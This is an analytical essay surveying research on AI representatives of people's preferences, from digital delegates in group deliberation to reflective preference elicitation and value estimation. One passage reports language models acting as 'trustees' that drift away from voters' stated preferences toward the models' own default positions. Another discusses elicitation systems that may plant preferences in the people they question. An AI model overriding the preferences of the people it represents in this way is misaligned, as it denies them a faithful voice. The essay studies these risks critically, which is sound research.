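The experiment used data from the Habermas Machine study, covering 1,662 episodes and 2,290 participants. In each episode, three to five people in the UK discussed one question. The researchers trained two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write each participant's critique of the draft statement. They set aside 330 episodes with 462 participants for testing, and no person or question appeared in both the training and test data.

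The researchers gave the models the participant's opinion on the question, the draft, and what the same person had written about other questions. When they replaced those other texts with a demographic profile, the smaller model became much worse at predicting the real critiques. Adding the profile to the texts made hardly any difference. But the researchers scored these predictions by the probability the model gave to the person's exact words, so some of the benefit of the other texts may have come from learning how people write rather than what they want.

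One of the published examples closely resembles the case of the woman in the wealth-tax discussion. The participant accepted some form of tax but warned that the wealthy would leave if it was too severe. Before training, the small model's response attacked the tax and introduced a revenue figure of £45 billion. After training, its response agreed with the draft and praised it for capturing "the nuances of the issue well". The trained large model's response also agreed, but added that the tax should not be so severe that people left the country. The participant had apparently made the same point in their opinion ("as I said earlier"), so the model probably only had to repeat it.

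The researchers then gave the artificial critiques to the mediator and compared the revised statement with the one that the real critiques had produced. They used an agreement model to estimate the payoffs of the participants whose critiques they had replaced. Those payoffs fell significantly with untrained models, whether the researchers replaced one critique or the whole group's, but fell little or not at all with trained models.

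In a second comparison, the researchers used PaLM 2, a much larger language model, to judge the revised statements against the originals. When they replaced one critique, the choice of model to write the substitute made little difference, and even the small untrained model came within 13% of the best possible result. When they replaced all the critiques, that model fell 30% short, and the trained 30-billion-parameter model did notably better than the rest.

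These results are encouraging, but the task is limited, because a representative that can read someone's opinion on the question under discussion doesn't have to work out which side the person is on. The untrained models are also a weak comparison, since they often failed to write a sensible critique. Comparing against them doesn't show how much a participant would lose if their representative always wrote "I agree".

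### How a bad representative could pass

If a mechanism ignores one of the participants, any substitute will count as representing that participant, even one that writes nonsense. Jarrett and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiment. They attributed the small differences after replacing one participant to the mediator, which they had observed disregarding outlier critiques. The mediator can't have disregarded them completely, because the estimated payoffs fell when an untrained model wrote one critique. But the problem is serious because people whose critiques are unlike everyone else's have the most to lose from a poor representative, and replacing them with one is least likely to change the result.

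The worst-case definition answers this objection well in principle. A representative that writes nonsense may lead to the same outcome under a mediator that ignores its contributions, but it will fail once the set of mechanisms includes one that uses them. The experiment, however, used only one mediator and one model of payoffs, so it didn't test the worst case. How demanding the definition is also depends on which mechanisms someone chooses to include. If one of them publishes every contribution word for word, and the payoff depends on the wording, only a clone gets a perfect score. The objection still applies if every mechanism in the set ignores dissenters.

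Errors can also cancel out. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse a decision by two people, each with a digital representative. Explaining oneself to the representative takes effort, and the less a person reveals, the more the representative falls back on the language model's default:

expected position = λ × (the person's preference) + (1 − λ) × (the model's default)

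The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more, and the decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Suppose Alice's support for a wealth tax is 8 out of 10, Bob's is 2 and the default is 5. If neither reveals anything, both representatives' positions are 5, so the decision is 5. This is the same decision Alice and Bob would have reached by speaking for themselves, even though neither representative's position reflects anything about the person it stands for.

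If Bob's support were also 8, the same silence would move the decision from 8 to 5. Chen and colleagues show that people who agree have a reason to stay fairly silent, since each can leave the explaining to the other. People on opposite sides of the default reveal more, to stop the other person from moving the decision away from what they want. So a close match between outcomes may reflect how opinions in the group are spread more than how good the representatives are. A mechanism that gave Alice's position more weight than Bob's would expose the error, which is another reason to test more than one mechanism.

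The definition depends on how much participants would like each outcome, but no participant in the experiment rated the new statements. An agreement model of the kind the first view relies on estimated these payoffs instead, so outcome equivalence doesn't avoid the problem of learning preferences from text. If the model is inaccurate for people who write unusually, its estimates could be high even when their representatives didn't serve them well.

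### Asking the people represented

Jarrett and colleagues call the payoff model a proxy and write that the fidelity of a representative is "most solidly grounded in human endorsement". This fits the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld's general theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, that a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. Two studies from 2026 suggest that endorsement is worth having but is not a reliable test of accuracy.

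In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK design agents to express their preferences about household energy. The participants tested their agents in an interview and corrected them, after which ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Fell then put new questions to the people and the agents separately. Their answers matched well in some cases and poorly in others. On a proposal to slow down car charging when renewable power is scarce, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was the one in favour. The participants never saw these answers. The agents also never chose "neither", though people sometimes did. One participant, whose view on another question was "50/50", complained that her agent had simply said yes, and the woman in the wealth-tax discussion might well have the same complaint. The sample is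 tiny, and Fell points out that people's own answers on unfamiliar subjects vary, but someone could plausibly approve of an agent after seeing only its corrected answers.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 Americans help divide a budget between AI safety priorities, using three methods. They discussed it themselves with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 with an agent and 6.1 with the single system. They rated the first two methods about equally fair. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between the first two methods. People may like taking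 part, and a definition based on outcomes does not count that.

Endorsement and outcome equivalence can also favour different agents. In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent brought the budget closer to its person's wishes if it wrote more, cooperated less or spoke later. Human participants with less cooperative agents were also keener on being represented, compared with speaking for themselves. But an agent that gets someone more than they would have got alone fails the test of Jarrett and colleagues, as does one that gets them less, even though most people who hire a lawyer would welcome the better result.

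Jarrett and colleagues also limit their proposal to simulation, in which designers use digital representatives to test a decision procedure before real people use it. They do not propose the representatives as substitutes for human accountability. This limit is sensible because a designer comparing two procedures can tolerate errors about individuals that would be unacceptable in a binding vote. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) still object that the people in such simulations cannot see or correct the models that represent them, even though the results may affect their lives.

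### Delegates and trustees

This view assumes that a representative should aim for the result the person would have brought about. Political theorists have disputed that for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a delegate, who follows the preferences of the people represented, from a trustee, who follows his or her own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol, saying that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would be betraying them. The theorist Hanna Pitkin thought it was a mistake to try to reconcile the two ideas.

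A model that passes the test of outcome equivalence is a kind of delegate, instructed to reach the same results as the person rather than to say the same words. A trustee for the woman in the discussion might first check whether wealth taxes do drive many rich people abroad. If they don't, it might support the tax on her behalf, even though she would have opposed it. She would have little reason to object if she accepted the evidence, but she would have more reason if the trustee decided that she cared too much about fairness.

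Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using four language models and 100 voter profiles that GPT-4o had invented. The policies covered ten contested topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person in the short and the long term, and the researchers combined the estimates:

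U = α × (short-term benefit) + (1 − α) × (long-term benefit)

The trustee voted for the option with the higher U. In another version, the model estimated benefits for six periods of five years, and the researchers discounted the later ones. One invented voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, the model voted against universal healthcare because of her politics. As a trustee, it scored "yes" at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and "no" at 75 and 50. Nothing in Maria's biography determines what α should be, but the trustee's vote depends on it. The two options tie at α = 0.5, so the trustee votes for universal healthcare if the long term counts for more than half, and against it if the long term counts for less.

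To find each model's default position, the researchers also asked it about every policy without mentioning a voter. On the contested topics, trustees that emphasised the long term moved towards these defaults. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee. For Claude Sonnet, the match rose from 57% to 72%. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles but fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, for Democratic ones. Agreement also rose much more for people on low incomes than for people on high ones.

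Trustees mostly moved towards the expert position on questions where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, went from 75% to almost 100%. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but are more biased on contested ones. The experiment doesn't quite establish that the decisions were better informed. The models' defaults almost always matched the expert position, so trustees that simply drifted towards the default would have produced both results. Distinguishing the two explanations would require questions on which experts agree and the model's default is wrong.

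Because the voters were invented, nobody could check whether the delegates had predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees had served their interests, either. The models are old, and GPT-4o mini's answers as a trustee changed with the wording of the question. Still, the results on contested topics are a good reason to be wary of software meant to vote in someone's long-term interest. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustees could give the companies that make the models a great deal of power over decisions, and they want any such system to disclose to its users that it may depart from their stated preferences.

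## Third view: people form their preferences while they talk

A delegate and a trustee would both need to know something about what the woman in the wealth-tax discussion wants. On the third view, even she may be unable to tell them, because she may never have considered how much emigration she would accept for the sake of fairness. If so, a model that predicts her vote is predicting an answer that she will put together when someone asks, and she might answer differently if asked in a different way.

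Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, applies this idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers and surgical treatments. People who drink tea every morning presumably don't work out each time whether they prefer it to coffee. The woman's values may also be stable. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?" for the idea that people in a new situation turn general values into particular preferences by reflecting. The woman can be sure that fairness matters and still have to work out what it implies for a 2% tax on fortunes above $50 million. On this view, a good method helps her do that and then records the result.

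Slovic illustrates the contrast with a joke about baseball umpires. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, which roughly matches the first view, in which preferences are facts that people report with some error. Another insists that the pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", which is closer to the third view, in which people form their preferences while they talk.

### Answers that change with the question

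The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. The two bets in each pair were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students imagined playing the bets and chose one from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

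Someone with a fixed ranking should ask more for the bet they chose. But 127 of the students asked more for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Students chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the reverse in only 3.1%. Carelessness can't explain this difference, because random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions about equally often. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted them. In a smaller experiment with real money, 11 of 14 students reversed at least some of the time.

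Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by how people arrive at each answer. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, so a large prize leads to a high price. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds.

An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how this can make a person lose points. A student three times preferred a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points to an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, and the riskier one at 500, 650 and finally 550. An experimenter who took his last answers literally could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would then have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and the experimenter could start again.

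The researchers interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how their reversals could lose them points. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

The effect also appeared among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino. For a typical pair of bets, Slovic reports that 88% of all players put a higher price on the riskier bet, as did 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. Knowing which bet a player had chosen therefore barely helped predict which one they would price higher. Similarly, a reward model trained on choices may be poor at predicting other kinds of answers.

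The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding of preference reversals by using better incentives and tighter controls, but they found reversals anyway. Later researchers did eliminate them, in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have learned what they really wanted, or they may just have learned to be consistent. A public discussion has no such penalties, so its participants are probably more like the students in the earlier experiments than the traders in these markets.

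Reversals also occur outside gambling. In an experiment on road safety that Slovic describes, people chose between a programme that saved more lives and one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life, and 67% chose the one that saved more. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that choosing makes people look for a good reason, and saving lives is an obvious one, while filling in a number makes them weigh one quantity against another.

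The same could happen to the woman in the discussion. If someone asks her for a yes or no, she might vote for the tax because fairness is easy to defend. If someone asks how much lost investment she would accept in exchange for the tax, she might think mainly about emigration and name a figure so low that it implies she opposes the tax.

Describing the same choice differently can change people's answers. Slovic also supports his case with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on this effect, known as framing. For example, a 2% tax on wealth above $50 million could be described as taking $1 million a year from someone with $100 million, or as leaving them with $99 million. Both descriptions are accurate, but one may get more support than the other.

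These experiments show that answers depend on the method of asking, but they don't show that people have no underlying preference. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to people overpricing the riskier bet. Slovic cautions that "overpricing" only describes how prices differ from choices, and that the experiments don't show which of the two is the true preference. The word therefore doesn't imply, as a defender of the first view could conclude, that choices reveal what people want and prices are a poor measure of it. The third view at least explains why the true preference has been so hard to identify.

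### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

Researchers can build a system that asks people questions without accepting the third view. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started from complete profiles of people's tastes in films. They deleted one item at a time and trained a language model to ask the question that would recover it. A second model played the user, answering from the profile or saying "I don't know" if the profile had no answer. A real person who had never thought about directors might answer anyway, and form a lasting preference by doing so.

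Blair, Larson and Law designed Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) for people who form their preferences while they talk. It helps a user decide what a value such as respect means in a particular setting, then judges new cases on the user's behalf. In their first study, the setting was a simulated grid of 36 squares containing apples and garbage. Four software agents each owned an orchard covering a quarter of the grid, and the blue one earned rewards for picking apples anywhere. The user judged whether the blue agent behaved respectfully.

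IRDA first selects a few examples that cover very different kinds of behaviour. It converts a large pool of recorded episodes into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into k clusters using k-means, which minimises the total squared distance between each episode and the average of its cluster. The user sees the episode closest to the centre of each cluster. For each one, she writes one to three sentences on whether the agent was respectful and why.

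A language model then reads her comments and guesses which features she is using. In an example from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, the model guesses that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It adds that she could also consider whether the agent picks up garbage or steals other agents' apples. She says which of these matter to her and why. If this has changed her mind, she can comment on the original episodes again.

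In the last stage, the system looks for cases it can't yet judge. For each episode in a second pool, the language model gives a probability p1 that the user would call it respectful and a probability p0 that she would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p1 − p0|

An episode with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a U of 0.2, and one with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has a U of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second episode first. The user explains her view of it, the system adds her explanation to the conversation, and the probabilities for similar episodes should move closer to 0 or 1. In principle this continues until U is below a chosen threshold for every episode in the pool.

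The whole conversation then serves as the reward model. An ordinary reward model stores what it has learned in its parameters, but here the language model's parameters stay fixed. To judge a new episode, the model receives a description of the setting, everything the user and the system wrote, and the episode in text form. The reward is 1 if "respectful" is more probable than "disrespectful", and 0 otherwise. Because the model reads whole episodes, it can apply rules about the order of events, such as one user's rule that a respectful agent clears up garbage before taking an apple. Anyone can read the conversation to see what information the model has, though not how it weighs each remark.

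### What the two studies found

The first study had 21 participants from the University of Waterloo. A second, with nine participants, used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, hitting different people or animals in each case. To save time, the researchers allowed at most one return to the original examples and one round of questions about uncertain cases. After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the system. According to the 2025 paper, the system ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

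In the first study, IRDA's balanced accuracy was 68%, against 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. (Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on respectful and disrespectful episodes, so guessing scores 50%.) In the second study, ordinary accuracy was 65% with reflection and 53% without, a difference of between two and three scenarios out of 20. With only nine participants, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from 4 to 27 percentage points. The gain in the first study is better established, but the system was still wrong about a third of the time.

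Participants had quite different ideas of respect. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.34 for the orchards and 0.46 for the car. In the conversations about the orchards, the researchers found 12 features that people used to judge respect. One participant used a single feature, three used seven, and only one pair of participants used the same set.

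This disagreement largely determined how IRDA compared with ordinary supervised learning, in which a small neural network learns only from labelled examples. For the orchards, a network trained on 30 of one person's labels reached 59%. A network trained on all 630 labels from everyone reached 48%, no better than guessing, because people disagreed about what was respectful. With four commented examples per person, IRDA did better than both networks.

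IRDA did worse for the car, reaching 65%. Networks that received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers, including how many of each type of character it involved, reached 79% when trained on one person's labels and 77% when trained on everyone's. Networks that learned from pictures reached 67% and 77%, respectively. IRDA used six examples per person instead of 30, so it is still attractive when labels are scarce. But where people mostly agree and the relevant features are already known, collecting more labels seems to work better than a reflective conversation.

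### Whether the system plants the preferences it records

Suppose a participant begins by thinking that respect means staying in one's own orchard. The system suggests that she could also consider garbage. She agrees that this sounds respectful and judges the 50 scenarios partly by what the agent does with garbage, and the system predicts her judgements well. Its accuracy doesn't show whether it helped her discover what she thinks or gave her a new opinion.

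The interviews confirm that the suggestions had an effect. Blair and colleagues name five participants in the first study who revised their idea of respect in response to the alternatives. Some narrowed what they were looking for, and others thought of respect in new ways. Another participant kept their original view. The researchers regard this as evidence of the value of reflection, and it may be, but participants who had simply picked up the system's ideas might describe the experience in much the same way.

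The accuracy figures can't settle the matter, because participants labelled the scenarios after the conversation. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the comparison system used only comments the same people wrote before reflecting. If the suggestions changed someone's definition of respect, those comments were out of date by the time of the test, and IRDA would have been more accurate whether the new definition was an improvement or an accident. A person who adopts features a language model proposed may also become easier for a language model to predict.

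The second study provides some evidence that reflection helps people communicate their preferences even when it doesn't change them, as Blair and colleagues conclude. Only one of the nine participants went back to revise earlier comments, and one said their rules had stayed the same throughout, yet the version with reflection still did better. This explanation is plausible, but the reflective version also had more text from each person, which might have helped however the system had obtained it.

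Neither study shows whether the preferences lasted. Participants labelled the scenarios straight after the conversation, taking 12 to 14 minutes on average, and nobody asked them again later. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that changes in preference that arose while people made a decision had disappeared a week later, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. They suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in future. If the new definitions of respect faded as quickly, IRDA would train an agent to follow a view that the participant no longer held.

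A better test would have participants label some scenarios before the conversation and again a week after it, and would randomly assign them different suggestions. If participants ended up caring about whichever issue they had read about, such as garbage or stolen apples, the system would be instilling preferences. If they considered the suggestions but mostly reached their own conclusions, the case for reflection would be much stronger.

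A defender of IRDA can reply that no way of asking is neutral. Even a bare choice between two bets draws attention to the odds, yet few people would say it plants a preference. Slovic quotes a proposal that designers of environmental policy surveys should see themselves as architects helping to build a defensible view, not as archaeologists uncovering an existing one. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that doctors help construct patients' preferences when they explain the options. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating their patients, but he offered no simple rules for it.

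Some influence is unavoidable, as the reply says, but that doesn't make all influence acceptable. The woman in the wealth-tax discussion would have little reason to object if a system asked whether she had thought about inheritance, and more reason if it raised only considerations against the tax or was simply very persuasive. The problem is worse at scale. A doctor influences only his or her own patients, but one language model could make the same suggestions to everyone in a national consultation, and the resulting agreement might be mistaken for public opinion.

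### Preferences that people can read and edit

One safeguard is to show people what the system has inferred about them and let them correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) does this for models that learn from choices. When someone picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans*, an ordinary preference model attributes the choice to thousands of numbers that mean nothing to that person.

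The researchers first had a language model write reasons for choosing each of many options, then condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth and action intensity for films, or privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas. They located each dimension in the embeddings of the options. The preference model then learned only ten weights, one per dimension, using the Bradley-Terry method. After each choice, the person saw the model's inferences about three dimensions. In one version of the experiment, people could keep or remove each inference. In another, they could change it on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love".

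These edits give a second estimate of the person's weights, θ̄, and the model chooses the final weights θ to minimise

(penalty for choices it predicts badly) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The middle term discourages extreme weights. The last term pulls the weights towards what the person said about themselves, and μ sets how strongly. At μ = 0, the edits have no effect and the model learns from choices alone. With a very large μ, the weights depend mostly on what people say and little on what they choose. Someone has to set μ, as with the parameter α in the group rules, although here the researchers could pick the value that best predicted other people's choices.

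They tested the method on 450 people with moral dilemmas and 449 with films, each making 20 choices. Using the named dimensions instead of ten random ones raised accuracy on choices the model had not been given by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Edits on the five-step scale added a further 2.3 and 2.6 points. Keeping or removing inferences added 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films. The edits helped most when the model had been given only a few choices.

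The film result counts against the hope that editing will expose planted preferences. Participants who could keep or remove inferences clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on choices alone. They also rated its predictions as more accurate, although the edits had not improved accuracy. Fell's participants may have made a similar mistake when they approved of agents that went on to answer some questions wrongly. People can apparently recognise themselves in a description even when it is no better at predicting what they will do.

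Editing still partly answers the objection, because it makes the system's influence visible. If a model inferred that the woman was indifferent to economic growth, she could tell it that she wasn't. But someone with no settled view may treat the model's inferences as suggestions and accept them. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may inherit the biases of the language model that wrote them. Participants could correct the model's inferences about those dimensions but could not add new dimensions. If none of the ten related to emigration, the woman would have no way to mention it.

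## Fourth view: the reasons people give show the values to be represented

On this view, a model should learn the reasons behind people's choices, because people can make the same choice for different reasons. The woman in the wealth-tax discussion and the man in her group who thinks any such tax is theft might both vote against the tax, but only she would be likely to change her vote if every country introduced the same tax.

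People who hold this view can accept that preferences often form during a conversation. The woman's vote may depend on how someone words the question, but fairness may still matter to her next year. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, make this argument for public policy. A household may have installed solar panels to protect the environment, to save money, for both reasons or for neither. A count of solar panels doesn't show which, so it helps little in predicting how households would respond to a new subsidy. A government that knew how citizens weighed sustainability against cost could reuse that knowledge in later decisions, if their values are as stable as psychologists such as Schwartz believe.

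### What it means to value something

Liscio and colleagues take their link between values and reasons from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. He holds that valuing something is, in part, treating it as a source of reasons when deciding what to do, so that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". A person who values privacy, for example, will give weight to how a new law affects hers. If she never considers this, even when the law would let officials read her letters, she presumably doesn't value privacy much, whatever she says. Someone can also value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting to have them, which counts against the view of some philosophers that valuing is a kind of desiring.

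Liscio and colleagues also argue that if people choose by deliberating about their values, the reasons they write down will mention those values. This is plausible but doesn't follow from Scheffler's claim, which concerns what people consider while they are deciding. When people report their reasons in writing, they can leave out something that mattered or include something that didn't. The woman, for example, might not mention fairness if she thought it was too obvious.

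### The critique of preference-based alignment

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give a more general argument for looking behind preferences. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI, which they break down into four theses:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a numerical score called utility can represent.
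2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection to the first thesis is that a preference contains too little information, since it ranks options without giving a reason for the ranking. Concepts such as "honest", "healthy" and "beautiful", which philosophers call thick concepts, contain more because they both describe a thing and evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from such concepts, so a model that has learned only the preferences is unlikely to predict how someone would evaluate an unfamiliar option.

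One way to represent values is to add them to the utility function and give each one a weight, much as Wojtowicz and colleagues did with their ten named dimensions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a good start but has two faults. First, a weighted sum assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Someone who must choose between a severe risk of poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. Second, many values are not simple features of an option. To judge whether one person helped another, for example, an observer has to work out what the second person was trying to do and whether the first person's action made it easier.

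They propose to model a decision in three stages. The first evaluates the options by each value separately. The second combines these evaluations into one ranking, which may leave some pairs of options unranked. The third uses that ranking to choose an action. In the woman's case, fairness favours the tax, concern for the economy counts against it, and she has not yet combined the two. A model with this structure could record that. But the proposal is a framework, not a tested method, and it leaves open how a researcher would learn how a particular person combines her values.

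Against the other three theses, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational people need not have complete preferences, that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, and that people's preferences change and conflict across contexts. They conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Someone could therefore accept the whole critique and still reject the idea that a model should represent each person's values.

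The practice they criticise is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The 79% figure is approximate, because pairs of reviewers disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a paper defined values. The 82% figure was likely to be high, because every paper in the sample cited at least one of four influential works, three of which are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback.

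### Points and reasons in a Dutch consultation

Liscio and colleagues tried to estimate people's values from a real consultation. In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about its future energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options. These were to let the municipality take the lead, let residents organise things themselves, let the market decide, generate energy on a large scale in a few places, focus on energy storage, or become a major supplier to the rest of the country. Participants could then write a reason for each option they had given points to, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 reasons in total.

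Four annotators had already marked the values in these reasons and agreed on a list of 18. Liscio and colleagues kept the five most frequent, which were cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They wanted to work out how each participant ranked them. This assumes that everyone can rank all five, perhaps with ties, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would dispute. Liscio and colleagues accept that some people may be unable to compare certain values, and treat complete rankings as a first step.

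The points apply to policies, so the researchers needed a table linking policies to values. They counted a value as relevant to a policy if participants together gave at least 20 reasons for that policy that mentioned the value. By this rule, all five values are relevant to the municipality taking the lead and to residents organising things themselves. Only cost-effectiveness and nature are relevant to large-scale generation in a few places.

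Suppose a resident gives 50 points to municipal leadership, 20 to residents organising things themselves and 30 to large-scale generation. She justifies the first by saying that somebody has to take charge, which counts as the value of leadership, and the second by saying that people should decide for themselves, which counts as self-determination. She gives no reason for the third.

The simplest method uses only her points. It scores each value by adding up the points she gave to the options it is relevant to, so cost-effectiveness and nature score 100 and the other three values score 70. By this method she seems to put cost-effectiveness and nature first, although she mentioned neither. The other methods are meant to resolve this kind of conflict.

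A second method counts only how often she mentions each value, not the points she gave it. Leadership and self-determination score one each, and the rest score zero. A third method keeps the ranking from her points and uses her reasons only to break ties. Cooperation then drops below leadership and self-determination, but cost and nature stay at the top.

The fourth method gives her reasons priority over her points. If she names one value in her reason for an option, the method assumes that any higher-scoring value she never mentioned played no part in her support for it. Cost-effectiveness and nature therefore each lose the 50 points from municipal leadership and the 20 from residents organising things themselves, which leaves them at 30, below the other three values.

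The fifth method compares her reasons with one another. She named leadership but not self-determination for the first option, and the reverse for the second. The method therefore treats each value as mattering only for the option where she named it, so leadership keeps 50 points and self-determination keeps 20. Liscio and colleagues also tried applying the fifth method, then the fourth, then the tie-break.

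| Method | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Reasons only (mentions) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Points, with reasons as tie-break | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 (ranked last) | 70 |
| Reasons before points | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Reasons compared with one another | 100 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
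| Combination | 30 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The fifth method takes points away only from values the person has named, which has an odd effect. In the example, both of her stated values end up below cooperation, which she never mentioned. The fourth method also favors cooperation, because it removes only values that started out above the ones she named. The combination corrects both results and puts leadership first.

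### How well the methods matched human readers

To compare the methods, two evaluators familiar with the consultation read a sample of participants' points and reasons. For pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, each evaluator judged which value mattered more to the participant. They made 1,047 judgements, of which 766 remained after the researchers removed the "I do not know" answers. Both evaluators judged 269 comparisons, and they agreed on only 122 (45%), with a kappa of 0.25.

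On those 122 comparisons, the combination matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as points alone. Counting mentions did almost as well as the combination, and giving reasons priority also did better than points alone. Comparing the reasons with one another did slightly worse than points alone, perhaps because of the effect in the example.

These results support the use of reasons, but the points-only method was easy to beat. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so that method gives it 100 for every participant and always ranks it first or joint first. The evaluators had also read the reasons, which favours methods that use them. The study measures whether a method's estimate of people's values matches the judgement of two informed outsiders. Nobody asked the participants whether either was right, which Liscio and colleagues agree would be the best test.

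Two methods can also match the evaluators about equally well but lead to different advice for a municipality. In the averages over all participants, counting mentions ranked leadership first, while the combination ranked cost-effectiveness and nature first, with leadership in the group below them.

The reasons may also add less information to the points than they seem to. Of the 458 mentions of leadership, 349 came from reasons for having the municipality take the lead, and 305 of the 391 mentions of self-determination came from reasons for letting residents organise things themselves. Someone who wants the municipality to lead "because the municipality should be in charge" has mostly restated the option, so counting her reason as a value adds little to the information already in her 50 points.

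### Choosing whom to question

When a participant's points and reasons conflict, either the software has misread the reason or the participant is inconsistent. A follow-up question could correct the software or prompt the participant to think again. Since few consultations can question everyone, Liscio and colleagues proposed starting with the people whose two rankings differ most.

They measured the difference by looking at every pair of values. A pair adds nothing if the two rankings agree about it, 1 if only one of them has a tie, and 2 if they put the values in opposite orders. With x set to 1 when a ranking puts value j above value k, −1 for the reverse and 0 for a tie, the distance is

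d = ½ Σ_j Σ_k |x_jk (from points) − x_jk (from reasons)|

For five values, the largest possible distance is 20. The resident in the example would score 12, and the average participant in the consultation scored 8.

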